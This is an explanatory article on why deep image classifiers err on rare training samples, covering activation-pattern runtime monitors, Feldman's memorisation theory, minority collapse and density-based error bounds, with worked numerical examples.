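# Rare training samples and unreliable classifier decisions

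## Rare samples, internal activations and the claim to be tested

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, or "fracture" or "no fracture" for an X-ray. Most image classifiers today are deep neural networks, which developers fit to large collections of labelled samples instead of writing them rule by rule. Such a network can be right in 99 cases out of 100 and still err often on one kind of input. Many people suspect that these failures cluster among kinds of input that had few training samples. A further suspicion is that the failures are reflected inside the network, where an uncommon kind of input may get an ordinary label through an unusual combination of internal values.

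If both suspicions are right, a program running beside the classifier, called a monitor, could pick out the decisions that deserve less trust. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) proposed one with automated driving in mind. *Detection and Mitigation of Rare Subclasses in Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Paterson, Calinescu and Picardi, 2019) proposed another and gave rare forms of disease as one motivating case.

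### From training samples to a label

Supervised training uses samples, each an input paired with its label. The network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. The training algorithm changes these until a loss function, which measures the gap between the network's outputs and the labels, is small on average over all the samples. A kind of input that makes up 1% of the samples contributes only 1% of the terms in that average. Developers then test the finished network on labelled samples that they kept out of training, and count the errors. The network then enters what the US standards agency NIST (2025) calls the deployment stage, in which it labels new inputs and nobody supplies the right answers.

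The formula consists of many small units called neurons. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2024) defines a neuron as a unit that multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns everything else into zero. For example, suppose a neuron has weights 2 and −1 and bias −0.5. Inputs of 1 and 0.5 give 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, so the neuron is on, with value 1. Inputs of 0.2 and 1 give 0.4 − 1 − 0.5 = −1.1, so the neuron is off.

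A layer is a group of neurons that take the same inputs, and its values are the inputs of the next layer. The last hidden layer is called the penultimate layer. The output layer computes a weighted sum of the penultimate layer's values for each class, called the class score, and the predicted label is the class with the highest score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total of the results. The softmax confidence is the probability of the predicted label.

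A network's softmax confidence, taken at face value, is a poor guide to how likely the network is to be right. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. This is partly because the exponential in the softmax turns a modest lead in the scores into a large lead in probability.

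### One label, two activation patterns

Suppose that a classifier of cats and dogs has a penultimate layer of four ReLU neurons, with values h1 to h4, and that its output layer computes:

- cat score = h1 + h2 + 2 × h3 + h4
- dog score = h2 + h4

Two photographs go through it.

| | Photograph A | Photograph B |
|---|---|---|
| Sums before ReLU | 2, 1, −0.5, −3 | −1, −2, 1, 1 |
| Neuron values after ReLU | 2, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
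| Activation pattern | on, on, off, off | off, off, on, on |
| Cat score, dog score | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Label and softmax confidence | cat, 88% | cat, 88% |

The two photographs produce identical outputs, but their activation patterns, the lists of which neurons are on and which are off, have nothing in common. All the inputs that share one pattern make up an activation region. Suppose the developers run 1,000 training photographs of cats through the finished network and record the patterns. If A's pattern appears 950 times and B's never appears, then the network has given B a familiar label in a way that the training record does not support. Cheng and colleagues turn this into a monitor by storing, for each class, a "comfort zone" of recorded patterns and their near neighbours.

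The classifier can still be right when a pattern is unrecorded, and B may well be a cat. Four neurons allow only 16 patterns, but Cheng and colleagues monitored a layer of 40 neurons in a digit classifier, which allows about 1.1 trillion. There were only 60,000 training images, so most possible patterns will be missing from any such record, however good the network is. The record is also crude, because it counts a neuron at 0.01 and a neuron at 10 both as on.

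### Rare, mislabelled, foreign and manipulated samples

An input can be unusual in several different ways, which the literature does not always distinguish. A rare class is a label with few training samples, such as "lynx" in a collection with 50 lynxes and 10,000 cats. A rare subclass is a kind of input with few samples inside a label that otherwise has many. For example, Paterson and colleagues counted 377 handwritten fours with a closed, triangular top among the 5,842 fours in a standard set of digits. Counting labels reveals a rare class but not a rare subclass, and often nobody has thought of the subclass as a distinct kind of input.

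Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, describes every class as a mixture of such subpopulations. Images of birds, for example, divide by species, angle and setting. He adds that the divisions depend on how the learning algorithm represents the data and need not match named categories. A dataset has a long tail when many rare subpopulations together make up a sizeable share of it. A training set drawn from such data will contain singletons, each the only sample from its subpopulation, and will miss some subpopulations altogether.

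A mislabelled sample can look just like a rare one to the algorithm. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) puts two pictures labelled "lobster" side by side, one of a real lobster in a cluttered scene and one of a crab. Both are hard to learn, but the lobster calls for better features or more pictures like it, and the crab for a corrected label. Telling the two cases apart is even harder with a singleton, because there are no other samples like it from which an algorithm could infer the right label, as Feldman points out.

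Wrong labels also weaken activation records. Once a network has fitted a crab mislabeled as a lobster, the crab counts as a correctly classified lobster, and its activation pattern enters the record as evidence of what lobsters look like.

An out-of-distribution input comes from a source or class that the training data do not cover. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) separates two cases. Under semantic shift, the input belongs to a new class, so no available label is right, as when a cat-and-dog classifier receives an airplane. Under covariate shift, a known label still applies but the appearance changes, as with a cartoon of a cat. A light-coloured cat in a collection of mostly dark ones comes from a sparse region of the training distribution, so a wrong label for it is an in-distribution error. The distinction is less clear when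 a kind of input is so rare that it exists in the population but happens to have no training sample.

Adversarial inputs, unlike rare samples, are made deliberately. An attacker alters a sample slightly so that the network outputs a label the attacker chose. According to NIST, the change can be too small for a person to notice. The original can be a typical sample, such as an ordinary picture of a cat, so a failure on the altered version is evidence of what a deliberate search can find and tells us little about how the network behaves where training samples are few.

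### How a failing subclass disappears in an average

Suppose a test set has 10,000 images, of which 100 (1%) belong to one rare subclass. The network mislabels 50 of these and 99 (1%) of the other 9,900, so its overall accuracy is 98.5%. If it had labeled every image in the subclass correctly, its accuracy would have been 99.0%. Mislabeling half of the subclass therefore lowers overall accuracy by half a percentage point, the product of the subclass's share (0.01) and its error rate (0.5). Developers could easily attribute a gap of that size to chance or to a slightly worse training run. The problem is even harder to detect with a smaller test set, because 1,000 images would include only about ten from the subclass, too few to distinguish an error rate of 50% from one of 30%.

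*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) found the same structure in hospital data. A network detected 98.1% of 643 hip fractures on X-rays. When a radiologist sorted the cases into subclasses, the rate for the 38 subtle fractures was 90.0%. The difference was statistically significant, but it is based on only about four missed patients. The finding also depended on a specialist who knew which subclasses to look for.

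### How to measure a monitor

A monitor gives every decision a suspicion score, and its user flags the decisions above some threshold. Precision is the share of flagged decisions that are wrong. Recall is the share of wrong decisions that are flagged. For example, a monitor might rank ten decisions from most to least suspect, with errors in places 1, 3 and 8. If the user flags the top four, two of those four are errors (precision 50%), and the user has flagged two of the three errors (recall 67%). Lowering the threshold can raise recall but usually lowers precision.

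The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen error ranks as more suspect than a randomly chosen correct decision. The example has 3 errors and 7 correct decisions, which form 21 pairs. The error in place 1 outranks all seven correct decisions, the one in place 3 outranks six, and the one in place 8 outranks two. The error therefore ranks higher in 15 of the 21 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.71. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

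When errors are rare, a detector can have a high AUROC and still raise many false alarms. Hendrycks and Gimpel used low softmax confidence as the suspicion score for a digit classifier that erred on 1.69% of its test images. The AUROC was 0.97, but the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the precision averaged over all levels of recall, was 0.48. Studies that report AUROC alone omit how many correct decisions someone must recheck for every error found, which is what an operator would most want to know.

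A monitor's performance also depends on what it is supposed to find. A monitor that flagged exactly the 100 images of the failing subclass above would detect rare inputs perfectly, but as an error detector it would have a precision of 50% and a recall of 34%, since 99 of the 149 errors lie outside that subclass.

### Three claims

The argument for distrusting a familiar label when it comes with an unfamiliar activation pattern conflates three claims: networks err more where training samples are few, internal activations reveal such cases, and activations reveal cases that softmax confidence misses. Any of these can hold without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

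A high error rate on a rare kind of input is not enough to link scarcity to error, because rare kinds may also be harder to classify. A rare kind can also be easier than a common one. In a set of limb X-rays, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that images with metal hardware made up only 11% of the abnormal cases, yet the network distinguished them from normal images better than it did abnormal cases overall (AUROC 0.98 against 0.91). Degenerative joint disease made up 43% of the abnormal cases and had the lowest AUROC, 0.76. A cleaner test changes the number of training samples while keeping the kind of input the same, as researchers at the University of York did by discarding about four fifths of the images of one digit at a time.

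Scarcity could raise the error rate without leaving a visible trace in the activations. Encouragingly, *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) cites evidence that a network's internal features often carry information about unlabelled subclasses. But training shapes those features to separate the labels, and differences that don't help with that may vanish. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The dogs' penultimate-layer values overlapped heavily with those of the cats, and a score based on distance from the training values separated dogs from familiar inputs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. Dogs were a new class in that experiment, not a rare subclass, but the mechanism should apply to both. If an uncommon sort of cat produces the same values as a common sort of dog, the network will classify it as a dog, and the activation pattern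 will look normal.

The comparison with confidence needs its own test, because confidence already detects errors well and requires no extra computation. The output layer computes the class scores from the penultimate layer, so confidence contains no information beyond the full set of neuron values. But an on/off record discards the sizes of those values, which confidence uses, so the record won't necessarily detect errors better. In the toy layer, the on/off pattern separates photograph B from photograph A, while confidence cannot. However, a third photograph with values 0.1, 3, 0 and 0 would share A's familiar pattern and get scores of 3.1 for cat and 3 for dog. Only its confidence of 52% would indicate a possible error.

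Experiments are needed to show which of these situations is more common. Cheng and colleagues note that a network may assign a high probability to a decision that their monitor flags. They count the errors among flagged images but do not check how many of those errors a simple confidence threshold would have caught. Answering the question requires comparing decisions of equal confidence to see whether those with unfamiliar activations are wrong more often. Even if they are, rarity might not be the cause, since the extra errors might come from blurred pictures of common things.

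## Statistical theory: what one example of a rare group can teach

A mathematical model can separate the effect of scarcity from that of difficulty by keeping the difficulty fixed and changing only the number of samples. Feldman proposed such a model in 2019 and presented it at STOC, a computing theory conference, in 2020. He wanted to explain why networks that fit nearly every training label, including the wrong ones, still do well on new inputs. He argued that a network cannot be accurate on rare kinds of input unless it learns some labels from a single sample.

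### Groups, frequencies and labels

In the model, inputs come from N subpopulations, or groups. Every group has one correct label and a frequency, which is its share of all inputs. The learning algorithm does not know the frequencies. To generate them, Feldman picks a number for each group at random from a fixed list, called the prior, and rescales the numbers to add up to 1. The algorithm then receives n training samples, with more from frequent groups. Later inputs have the same frequencies.

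Feldman's theory matters most when the labels of other groups do little to help predict the label of a group that has no training sample. This happens either because the labels follow no pattern or because finding the pattern would take too much computation. In the extreme case, the algorithm can only guess the group's label until its training data includes a member of the group. With ten equally common classes, nine out of ten guesses will be wrong on average.

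### Useful singletons look like useless ones

One of Feldman's examples has n/2 groups with frequency 1/n and n²/2 groups with frequency 1/n². If n = 1,000, half of all inputs come from 500 groups that each supply one input in a thousand, and the other half come from 500,000 groups that each supply one in a million. A group with frequency 1/1,000 has a 37% chance of appearing exactly once among 1,000 samples, so about 184 of the 500 more frequent groups will appear exactly once in the training set. About 500 of the very rare groups will also appear exactly once.

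Learning the label of one of those 184 singletons lets the network classify another 0.1% of all future inputs correctly. Learning one of the other 500 gains a thousandth of that. But the algorithm can't distinguish the two kinds, because each singleton is a sample from a group that has appeared once. If it ignored all the singletons, it would have to guess on 18.4% of future inputs. The best policy is therefore to fit every singleton, including the hundreds that barely improve accuracy.

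### What it costs to ignore a singleton

Feldman's main theorem puts a price on each singleton that the trained network mislabels:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × expected number of mislabelled singletons

τ₁ = E[α² (1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α (1 − α)^(n−1)]

Here α is the frequency of a group and E is an average over the frequencies that a group may have. The chance that a group with frequency α appears exactly once is n × α(1 − α)^(n−1), because one sample must come from the group, the other n − 1 must not, and the one sample can be in any of n positions. The denominator is the average of this chance, without the factor n. The numerator has an extra factor of α inside the average, so the ratio τ₁ is the average frequency of a group with exactly one sample in the training set. A network that gets such a group wrong will, on average, err on a share τ₁ of future inputs.

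In the example with 1,000 samples, τ₁ is about 0.00027, or 0.27/n. It would be far smaller without the groups whose frequency is near 1/n. A large number of singletons is not enough to make them worth learning. If all inputs came from a million equally frequent groups, nearly all of the 1,000 samples would be singletons, yet ignoring every one of them would affect only 0.1% of future inputs.

Feldman's main numerical example uses a Zipf distribution, in which the frequency of the i-th most common group is proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 groups and 50,000 samples, about 17% of the samples (some 8,500) are singletons, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. It is below 1/n because many singletons come from much rarer groups that were sampled by luck. The groups with one sample together make up about 8% of all inputs (8,500 × 0.47/50,000). With ten equally common classes, a network that guesses on these inputs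 will get nine tenths of them wrong. This adds about 7 percentage points to the lowest achievable error, which is about 15% and comes entirely from groups with no training sample.

| Training samples from the input's group | Share of future inputs | Error rate if the network fits all samples | Error rate if it ignores singletons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 90% | 90% |
| One | 8% | 0% | 90% |
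| Two or more | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| All inputs | 100% | about 15% | about 22% |

The size of the loss depends on the number of classes. With two classes, a guess is right half the time, so ignoring the singletons adds 4 percentage points to the optimal error of 8.5%. In both versions, a network that has fitted one correctly labelled sample from a group makes no more errors on that group than a network that has fitted a hundred. This is much better than we would expect if rare samples made decisions unreliable.

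### The same difficulty with fewer samples

The model still predicts more errors in a part of the data that has fewer samples overall, because more of its groups will have none. Feldman works out a case with ten classes and 5,000 groups under a Zipf distribution, where the lowest achievable error is 1.8% with 50,000 samples and 11.3% with 10,000. He then imagines a population in which five sixths of the inputs come from one such problem and one sixth from another of equal difficulty. Even with the best possible algorithm, the smaller part has about six times the error of the larger part because it has a fifth as many samples.

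Anything that limits memorisation widens the gap. Feldman defines the memorisation value of a training sample as the chance that a network labels it correctly after training with it, minus the chance after training without it. A singleton that the network fits, but could otherwise only guess among ten classes, has a value of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Penalties on large weights, compression of the network and differential privacy (training methods that limit how much any one sample can change the outputs) can all keep this value low. Capping every sample's value at 0.5 raises the error by at least about 1.5 points in the larger part and 3.5 in the smaller.

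### From one sample to its whole group

The calculations so far treat all members of a group as identical, but two photographs of the same bird species differ, and a network could fit one and mislabel the other. Feldman therefore assumes what he calls coupling between the network's prediction on a training sample and its prediction on a random new input from the same group. Coupling of strength λ₁ means that, for groups with one sample, the probability of any given prediction differs between the two by at most 1 − λ₁. For example, if λ₁ is 0.9 and the network always labels the one training picture "lynx", it will label new members of that group "lynx" at least 90% of the time. Each singleton that the network fails to fit then adds λ₁ × τ₁ to its expected error.

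Coupling holds for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training sample, if the members of each group are closer to one another than to members of any other group. Feldman also proves it for linear classifiers that separate the classes by a wide margin, provided that different groups lie in nearly unrelated directions. His example of such data has on the order of n² dimensions for n samples, or 2.5 billion for 50,000 samples, whereas the layer that Cheng and colleagues monitored had 40 neurons. Coupling may well hold with far fewer dimensions than the proof uses, but for deep networks Feldman offers only an analogy, which is that their last hidden layer has some properties of both simpler classifiers. He and Chiyuan Zhang later tested the idea on real networks by leaving samples out of training.

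Coupling spreads wrong labels as effectively as right ones. If the only training picture of an unusual lobster is labeled "crab", a strongly coupled network will call most such lobsters crabs. Fitting the label is still best as long as it is more likely to be right than any other label. Ignoring it increases the expected error by τ₁ times the difference between the probability that the given label is right and the probability that the most likely alternative is right.

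Suppose annotators replace one label in five with a random choice among ten classes, and nothing else in the data indicates the right label. Each label then has an 82% chance of being right and a 2% chance of being any particular wrong class, so the margin is 0.8. The best algorithm will fit every singleton and be wrong about the whole group in 18% of cases. With three samples, it could take the most common label, choosing at random in a tie, and be wrong in only about 6% of cases. The risk that a single label is wrong is a better reason than scarcity alone to distrust a decision that depends on one sample.

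### Which assumptions matter

The groups in Feldman's model do not overlap. He shows that a small overlap changes the result only slightly, and argues informally that the same effect should remain with larger overlaps. Bounds based on how densely the training samples surround an input do not require fixed groups.

To satisfy the assumption that all members of a group share a label, one can always split a mixed group into purer ones, but these smaller groups are rarer. A group with ten training samples might split into ten groups with one sample each, and some groups might have none. Coupling also becomes less plausible, because the network must treat similar inputs on either side of the split differently.

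The model also assumes that inputs arrive in deployment with the same frequencies as in training. If a rare disease is ten times as common at a clinic as in the training data, misclassifying it adds ten times as much to the overall error as τ₁ implies.

The most doubtful assumption for a modern network is that it learns nothing about one group from samples of another. Feldman's numerical examples depend on this assumption, though his theorem does not. If a network can infer a singleton's label from the rest of the data, it will often get that label right without memorising it, and the predicted loss shrinks.

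*Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) analyses a model in which transfer is easy. Each input combines a few features from a long list, and the correct output is the weighted sum of those features. Suppose the algorithm has learned from many samples that the common features A and B have weights 2 and 3. One sample contains A, B and the rare feature C, and its output is 9, so C must have weight 4. If the algorithm learns in the same way from another sample that the rare feature D has weight 1, it can predict the output for an input with both C and D, even though no training sample contained both.

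Zhou and his co-authors prove that, without noise in the training outputs, the algorithm recovers the weights of nearly all the features that appear in training, including many that appear only once. With noise, a weight learned from one sample includes all the noise in that sample. The bound on a rare feature's squared error is inversely proportional to the number of samples that contain the feature, so the bound with ten samples is a tenth of the bound with one. Errors also accumulate when an input combines several rare features, because the prediction includes the noise from each of them.

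The proof works because most training samples contain at most one rare feature, which leaves one unknown to solve for. This requires the feature frequencies to fall quickly. If the frequency of the i-th feature is proportional to 1/i^α, Zhou and colleagues need α above 1 without noise and above 2 with it. A Zipf distribution like Feldman's has α = 1, and in their simulations with 1,000 samples and 10,000 features, errors rose at that value. The comparison is loose because features are not groups, but it suggests that the tail in Feldman's example may be too heavy for this kind of transfer to work well. The theory also covers only linear models. Zhou and colleagues found that the ability of small neural networks to recombine features depended on the architecture, and they warn that memorising a mislabelled rare feature can do harm.

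Even so, the result is a reason not to distrust every unfamiliar input. A network that has learned each part of an input may classify it reliably even if the whole input resembles no training sample. A monitor that looks for unrecorded activation patterns could flag such an input unnecessarily.

Researchers also disagree about whether useful singletons are impossible to recognise. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) describe mislabelled samples and useful samples of rare groups as statistically indistinguishable during training in *SoK*, a review of research on memorisation. In a 2025 survey, Li and colleagues criticise the long-tail theory for failing to separate atypical samples from noise. They describe checks, which they credit to Nicholas Carlini and co-workers, based on how much separately trained networks agree about a sample and how well its label survives adversarial changes. Genuine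 rare samples are supposed to score higher than outliers on both.

The two positions conflict less than they appear to. In Feldman's basic model, a sample's only content is the identity of its group, so an algorithm can use only counts and labels. A real image contains much more, and a corrupted scan may look nothing like a clear picture of a rare fracture. The theory does not rule out that this extra information helps, but how often it does is an empirical question.

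### When a whole class is rare

In Feldman's model, extra samples of common groups do not harm a rare group whose samples the algorithm has fitted. Real networks can behave differently because all classes share the same parameters. Fang, He and colleagues (2021) identified such an effect in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* and named it minority collapse.

Fang and colleagues simplify the network by ignoring everything below the penultimate layer. They treat each training sample's penultimate values as freely adjustable and look for the values and output weights that minimize the loss, with a limit on the average squared size of each. If all classes have equally many samples, the solution is symmetrical. All samples of a class get identical penultimate values, and the output weights, pictured as one arrow per class, point as far apart as possible. With ten classes, the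 angle between any two arrows is about 96°.

The researchers then gave some classes R times as many samples as the others. As R grows, the arrows of the rare classes move closer together, and at some finite value of R they coincide. This happens because the rare classes contribute little to the average loss, so using the limited weights to separate the common classes reduces it more. Once the arrows coincide, the rare classes all get the same score for any given input, so the network can't tell them apart.

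Fang and colleagues found the finite threshold by numerical calculation and proved the collapse only as R goes to infinity. In *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, Hong and Ling (2023) derived a finite threshold for a similar model with a penalty on large weights and activations. The predictions for rare classes merge once the strength of the penalty reaches √n_B/N, where n_B is the number of samples in each rare class and N is the total number of samples. This threshold matched their experiments, although the theory overestimated the penalty at which the predictions for all classes merge. Adding samples of common classes lowers the threshold by increasing N, so it can cause a collapse even when the number of rare samples stays the same.

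In real networks, full collapse seems to need extreme conditions. Fang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, with seven common classes and three rare ones. The rare arrows coincided at a ratio of 3,000 on pictures of clothing, which left two images per rare class, and at 5,000 on small colour photographs, which left one. In another experiment, more relevant to ordinary imbalance, they kept six clothing images in each rare class and compared training with six or 6,000 images in each common class. The additional images lowered accuracy on the rare classes, to between 6% and 34% depending on the network and class split. Part of this drop would occur with any sensible algorithm, because a common label is more likely to be right for a doubtful image when common classes are 1,000 times as frequent.

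Copying the rare images many times raised accuracy on the rare classes by between 3 and 37 percentage points. These gains are somewhat inflated because Fang and colleagues tried four copying rates and reported the one that did best on the test images. The highest rate, which balanced the classes completely, never gave the best result. Copies add no new information about a class, so the improvement must come from giving the rare classes more weight in training. Some errors on rare classes therefore result from how the network learned rather than from a lack of information in the samples.

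Minority collapse would be partly visible in the softmax confidence. If three rare classes always get equal scores, none of them can have a probability above one third. But the classifier can still give a rare input a common label with high confidence.

The implications for activation patterns are mixed. *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Features Model* (Dang, Tran and colleagues, 2024) derives an exact collapse threshold for penultimate values that cannot be negative, as with ReLU neurons. In its solution, the average penultimate values of different classes are at right angles to each other. Because the values cannot be negative, no neuron is on for two classes, so an input that turned on the neurons of two classes at once would stand out. However, all training samples of a class also have identical penultimate values, so a network close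 to this solution would leave no separate trace of a rare subclass in its training record.

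## Error bounds that grow where training samples are sparse

Feldman's model sorts inputs into fixed groups, but real data don't come with a list of groups. A ReLU network divides its inputs into activation regions, one for each activation pattern. Ji, Pascanu and colleagues used these regions to derive an upper bound on error that rises as training samples become sparser around an input (*Test Sample Accuracy Scales with Training Sample Density in Neural Networks*, 2021; presented at the Conference on Lifelong Learning Agents, 2022). The bound is too loose to guarantee much, but it ranked decisions by reliability about as well as the other methods they tested.

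### One linear function per region

Consider a network with a single input x and two neurons:

- h1 = ReLU(x)
- h2 = ReLU(x − 1)
- score = 2 × h1 − 3 × h2

| Input | Activation pattern | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | off, off | 0 |
| Between 0 and 1 | on, off | 2x |
| Above 1 | on, on | 3 − x |

Within each region the score follows a straight line, and it bends only where a neuron switches on or off. Larger ReLU networks work the same way. An active ReLU outputs its input and an inactive one outputs zero, so once we know which neurons are on, the network reduces to a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. Ji and colleagues call this function the region's subfunction.

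Two neurons allow four patterns, but only three occur here, because no x is both below 0 and above 1. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) found that the number of regions typically stays far below the theoretical maximum before and during training.

Each region has its own formula, called a subfunction, so a network could be accurate in one region and inaccurate in another. We can treat each subfunction as a small classifier and judge it by the training samples in its region.

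### A bound for one region

Suppose that Nᵢ training samples fall in region i. The observed error is the share of them that the network mislabels, and the true error is the share it would mislabel among all possible inputs in the region. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent numbers between 0 and 1 is likely to stray from its expected value. With probability at least 1 − δ, it gives:

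true error ≤ observed error + √(log(2/δ) / (2Nᵢ))

The square root is the margin. For δ = 0.05, the natural logarithm of 2/δ is 3.69, and the margins are as follows.

| Training samples in the region | Margin |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 1.36 |
| 0 | infinite |

If the network labels all ten samples in a region correctly, its true error there could still be as high as 43%. With only one sample, the bound exceeds 100%, so it doesn't rule out any error rate.

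Even these margins are too optimistic if the samples also trained the network. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a learning algorithm chooses its classifier after seeing the sample, so the same data are used both to fit the model and to estimate its error. A network that has memorised ten wrong labels has an observed error of zero on them. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (Gorriz, 2026) adds an explicit penalty for this reuse of data to a bound for linear classifiers. For deep networks, penalties that depend on the number of parameters are often so large that the bound exceeds 100%. Ji and colleagues treat the network as fixed because they want to rank the decisions of a single network, but this does not remove the bias in its training errors.

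### Nearly every region is empty

A more basic problem is that deep networks have too many regions. *Neural networks behave as hash encoders* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2021) measured how often samples share a region. If n samples occupy m regions, their redundancy ratio is (n − m)/n, so 60,000 images in 59,940 regions would have a ratio of 0.001. In well-trained networks for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the ratio was close to zero, which means that nearly every region that contained a training sample contained only one.

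Ji and colleagues note that new images almost always fall in regions with no training sample. The bound is infinite there, whether the decision is right or wrong. One of their networks still labelled 92% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so a pattern across the whole network that no training sample produced is not evidence of an error.

Sharing a region with other inputs is not evidence that an input is familiar either. When He and colleagues fed random noise images to small digit classifiers, the redundancy ratio exceeded 0.8, meaning that the number of regions occupied was less than a fifth of the number of images. Regions seem to be larger away from the training data.

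Recording fewer neurons makes regions larger. In a network with five hidden layers of 40 neurons, He and colleagues found that inputs shared regions more often when they recorded only a later layer than when they recorded only an earlier one. But larger regions mix more kinds of input, and if the whole input space were one region, every decision would get the same bound.

### Borrowing evidence from neighbouring regions

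Ji and colleagues instead let training samples in one region count as partial evidence about others, which makes sense because regions share parameters. In the two-neuron network, the weight 2 on h1 affects the score both for inputs between 0 and 1 and for inputs above 1. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) proves that if two patterns differ in one neuron, the matrices of their linear functions differ by a matrix of rank one, the lowest rank possible unless the matrices are equal.

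The Hamming distance between two patterns is the number of neurons in which they differ. In a network with one hidden layer, it equals the number of neuron boundaries that a straight line between the two inputs crosses, according to *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks* (2026). Experiments by He and colleagues suggest that nearby patterns tend to have the same label. The researchers classified digits by a vote among the nearest recorded patterns, ignoring the sizes of the neuron values, and got 98.6% to 99.5% right with five networks.

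Hamming distance measures the distance between inputs less reliably in deeper networks. Along a straight line, a neuron in the first layer switches at most once, but a later neuron can switch on and off repeatedly. *The Space Between* (2025) illustrates two regions that are closer to each other in Hamming distance than to a region between them. This closeness can be useful if the network has learned to treat two very different pictures of a cat alike, but harmful if it confuses an uncommon cat with a dog.

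The method assigns every pair of patterns a weight k(i, j) that shrinks as their Hamming distance grows. The density of pattern i is:

P(hᵢ) = Σⱼ Nⱼ k(i, j) / Σₗ Σⱼ Nⱼ k(l, j)

The numerator counts the training samples around pattern i, giving less weight to distant ones. The denominator sums these counts over all patterns, so the densities add up to 1.

In a layer of three neurons, for example, 900 of 1,000 training samples might have the pattern on, on, off and the other 100 on, off, off. The weight is 1 for identical patterns and halves with each neuron that differs. No samples have the pattern off, off, on, which differs from the first pattern in three neurons and from the second in two, so its weighted count is 900/8 + 100/4 = 137.5. The counts of all eight patterns add up to 3,375, so its density is 137.5/3,375, or about 0.041.

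### Where the factor 1/P comes from

The smoothed error of pattern i adds up contributions from all N training samples:

smoothed error(hᵢ) = (1/N) Σₓ k(x, i) r(x) / Σⱼ P(hⱼ) k(x, j)

Here r(x) is 1 if the network mislabels sample x and 0 otherwise, and k(x, i) is the weight between the pattern of x and pattern i. The denominator is a sum of nonnegative terms, one of which is P(hᵢ) × k(x, i), so it is at least that large. Therefore, no sample can contribute more than 1/(N × P(hᵢ)).

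Hoeffding's inequality also applies to sums. If each of N independent contributions lies between 0 and c, their sum stays within c × √(N log(2/δ)/2) of its expected value with probability at least 1 − δ. Substituting c = 1/(N × P(hᵢ)) gives Ji and colleagues' bound:

expected smoothed error ≤ observed smoothed error + (1/P(hᵢ)) × √(log(2/δ) / (2N))

The expectation is over new datasets with the same number of samples in each region. In the three-neuron example, the margins at δ = 0.05 are:

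| Pattern | Training samples | Density | Margin from its own region | Smoothed margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on, on, off | 900 | 0.281 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| on, off, off | 100 | 0.163 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| off, off, off | 0 | 0.081 | infinite | 0.53 |
| off, off, on | 0 | 0.041 | infinite | 1.05 |

Smoothing keeps the margin finite in empty regions but enlarges it in occupied ones. The proof assumes the worst case, in which every sample could make the largest possible contribution. Suppose one region contains 500 of 50,000 training samples and all other regions have zero weight. The first region's density is 0.01 and its smoothed margin is 0.61, ten times the 0.06 that the simple bound gives for 500 samples.

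### Why the bound guarantees so little

With 50,000 training samples and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.0061. The margin is about 0.06 for a density of 0.1, 0.6 for a density of 0.01 and 6 for a density of 0.001. It is below 1 only if the density is above 0.0061. Since the densities add up to 1, at most 164 patterns can have a margin below 1.

In practice the densities are much lower. Ji and colleagues recorded only the last ReLU layer, because a whole deep network had too many patterns to handle. They also had no practical way to list the patterns that real inputs can produce, so they spread the density over every possible on-off combination of neurons. With their 42,500 training images and a layer of 40 neurons, like the one Cheng and colleagues monitored, a pattern of average density would have a margin of about seven billion. Ji and colleagues took the logarithm of the bound to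 make the numbers manageable.

The smoothed error also differs from an ordinary error rate. In the three-neuron example, if the network mislabelled all 1,000 training samples, the ordinary error rate would be 1 for every pattern with samples, but the smoothed error would be 1.69 for the pattern with 900 samples and 0.25 for off, off, on. This is because the formula distributes each sample's error among the patterns and assigns little of it to remote ones. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing introduces a bias that unlimited data would not remove, but they argue that a good choice of weights makes it unimportant in practice. That may be true for ranking decisions, but the bound is still not a guarantee about the error rate in a particular region.

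The errors of neighbouring samples also hardly affect the ranking when the margin is this large. In the 40-neuron layer, with one of the weightings that Ji and colleagues used, the smoothed error could not exceed 3 even if every training label were wrong. That is negligible next to a margin in the billions, so the score is effectively a ranking by density.

### No guarantee and a probable error

A margin of 6 means the bound permits any error rate from 0% to 100%, so it does not imply that an error is likely. The network may have learned a rule that works equally well in a sparse region, as in the models of Zhou and colleagues, where familiar parts combine into unfamiliar inputs.

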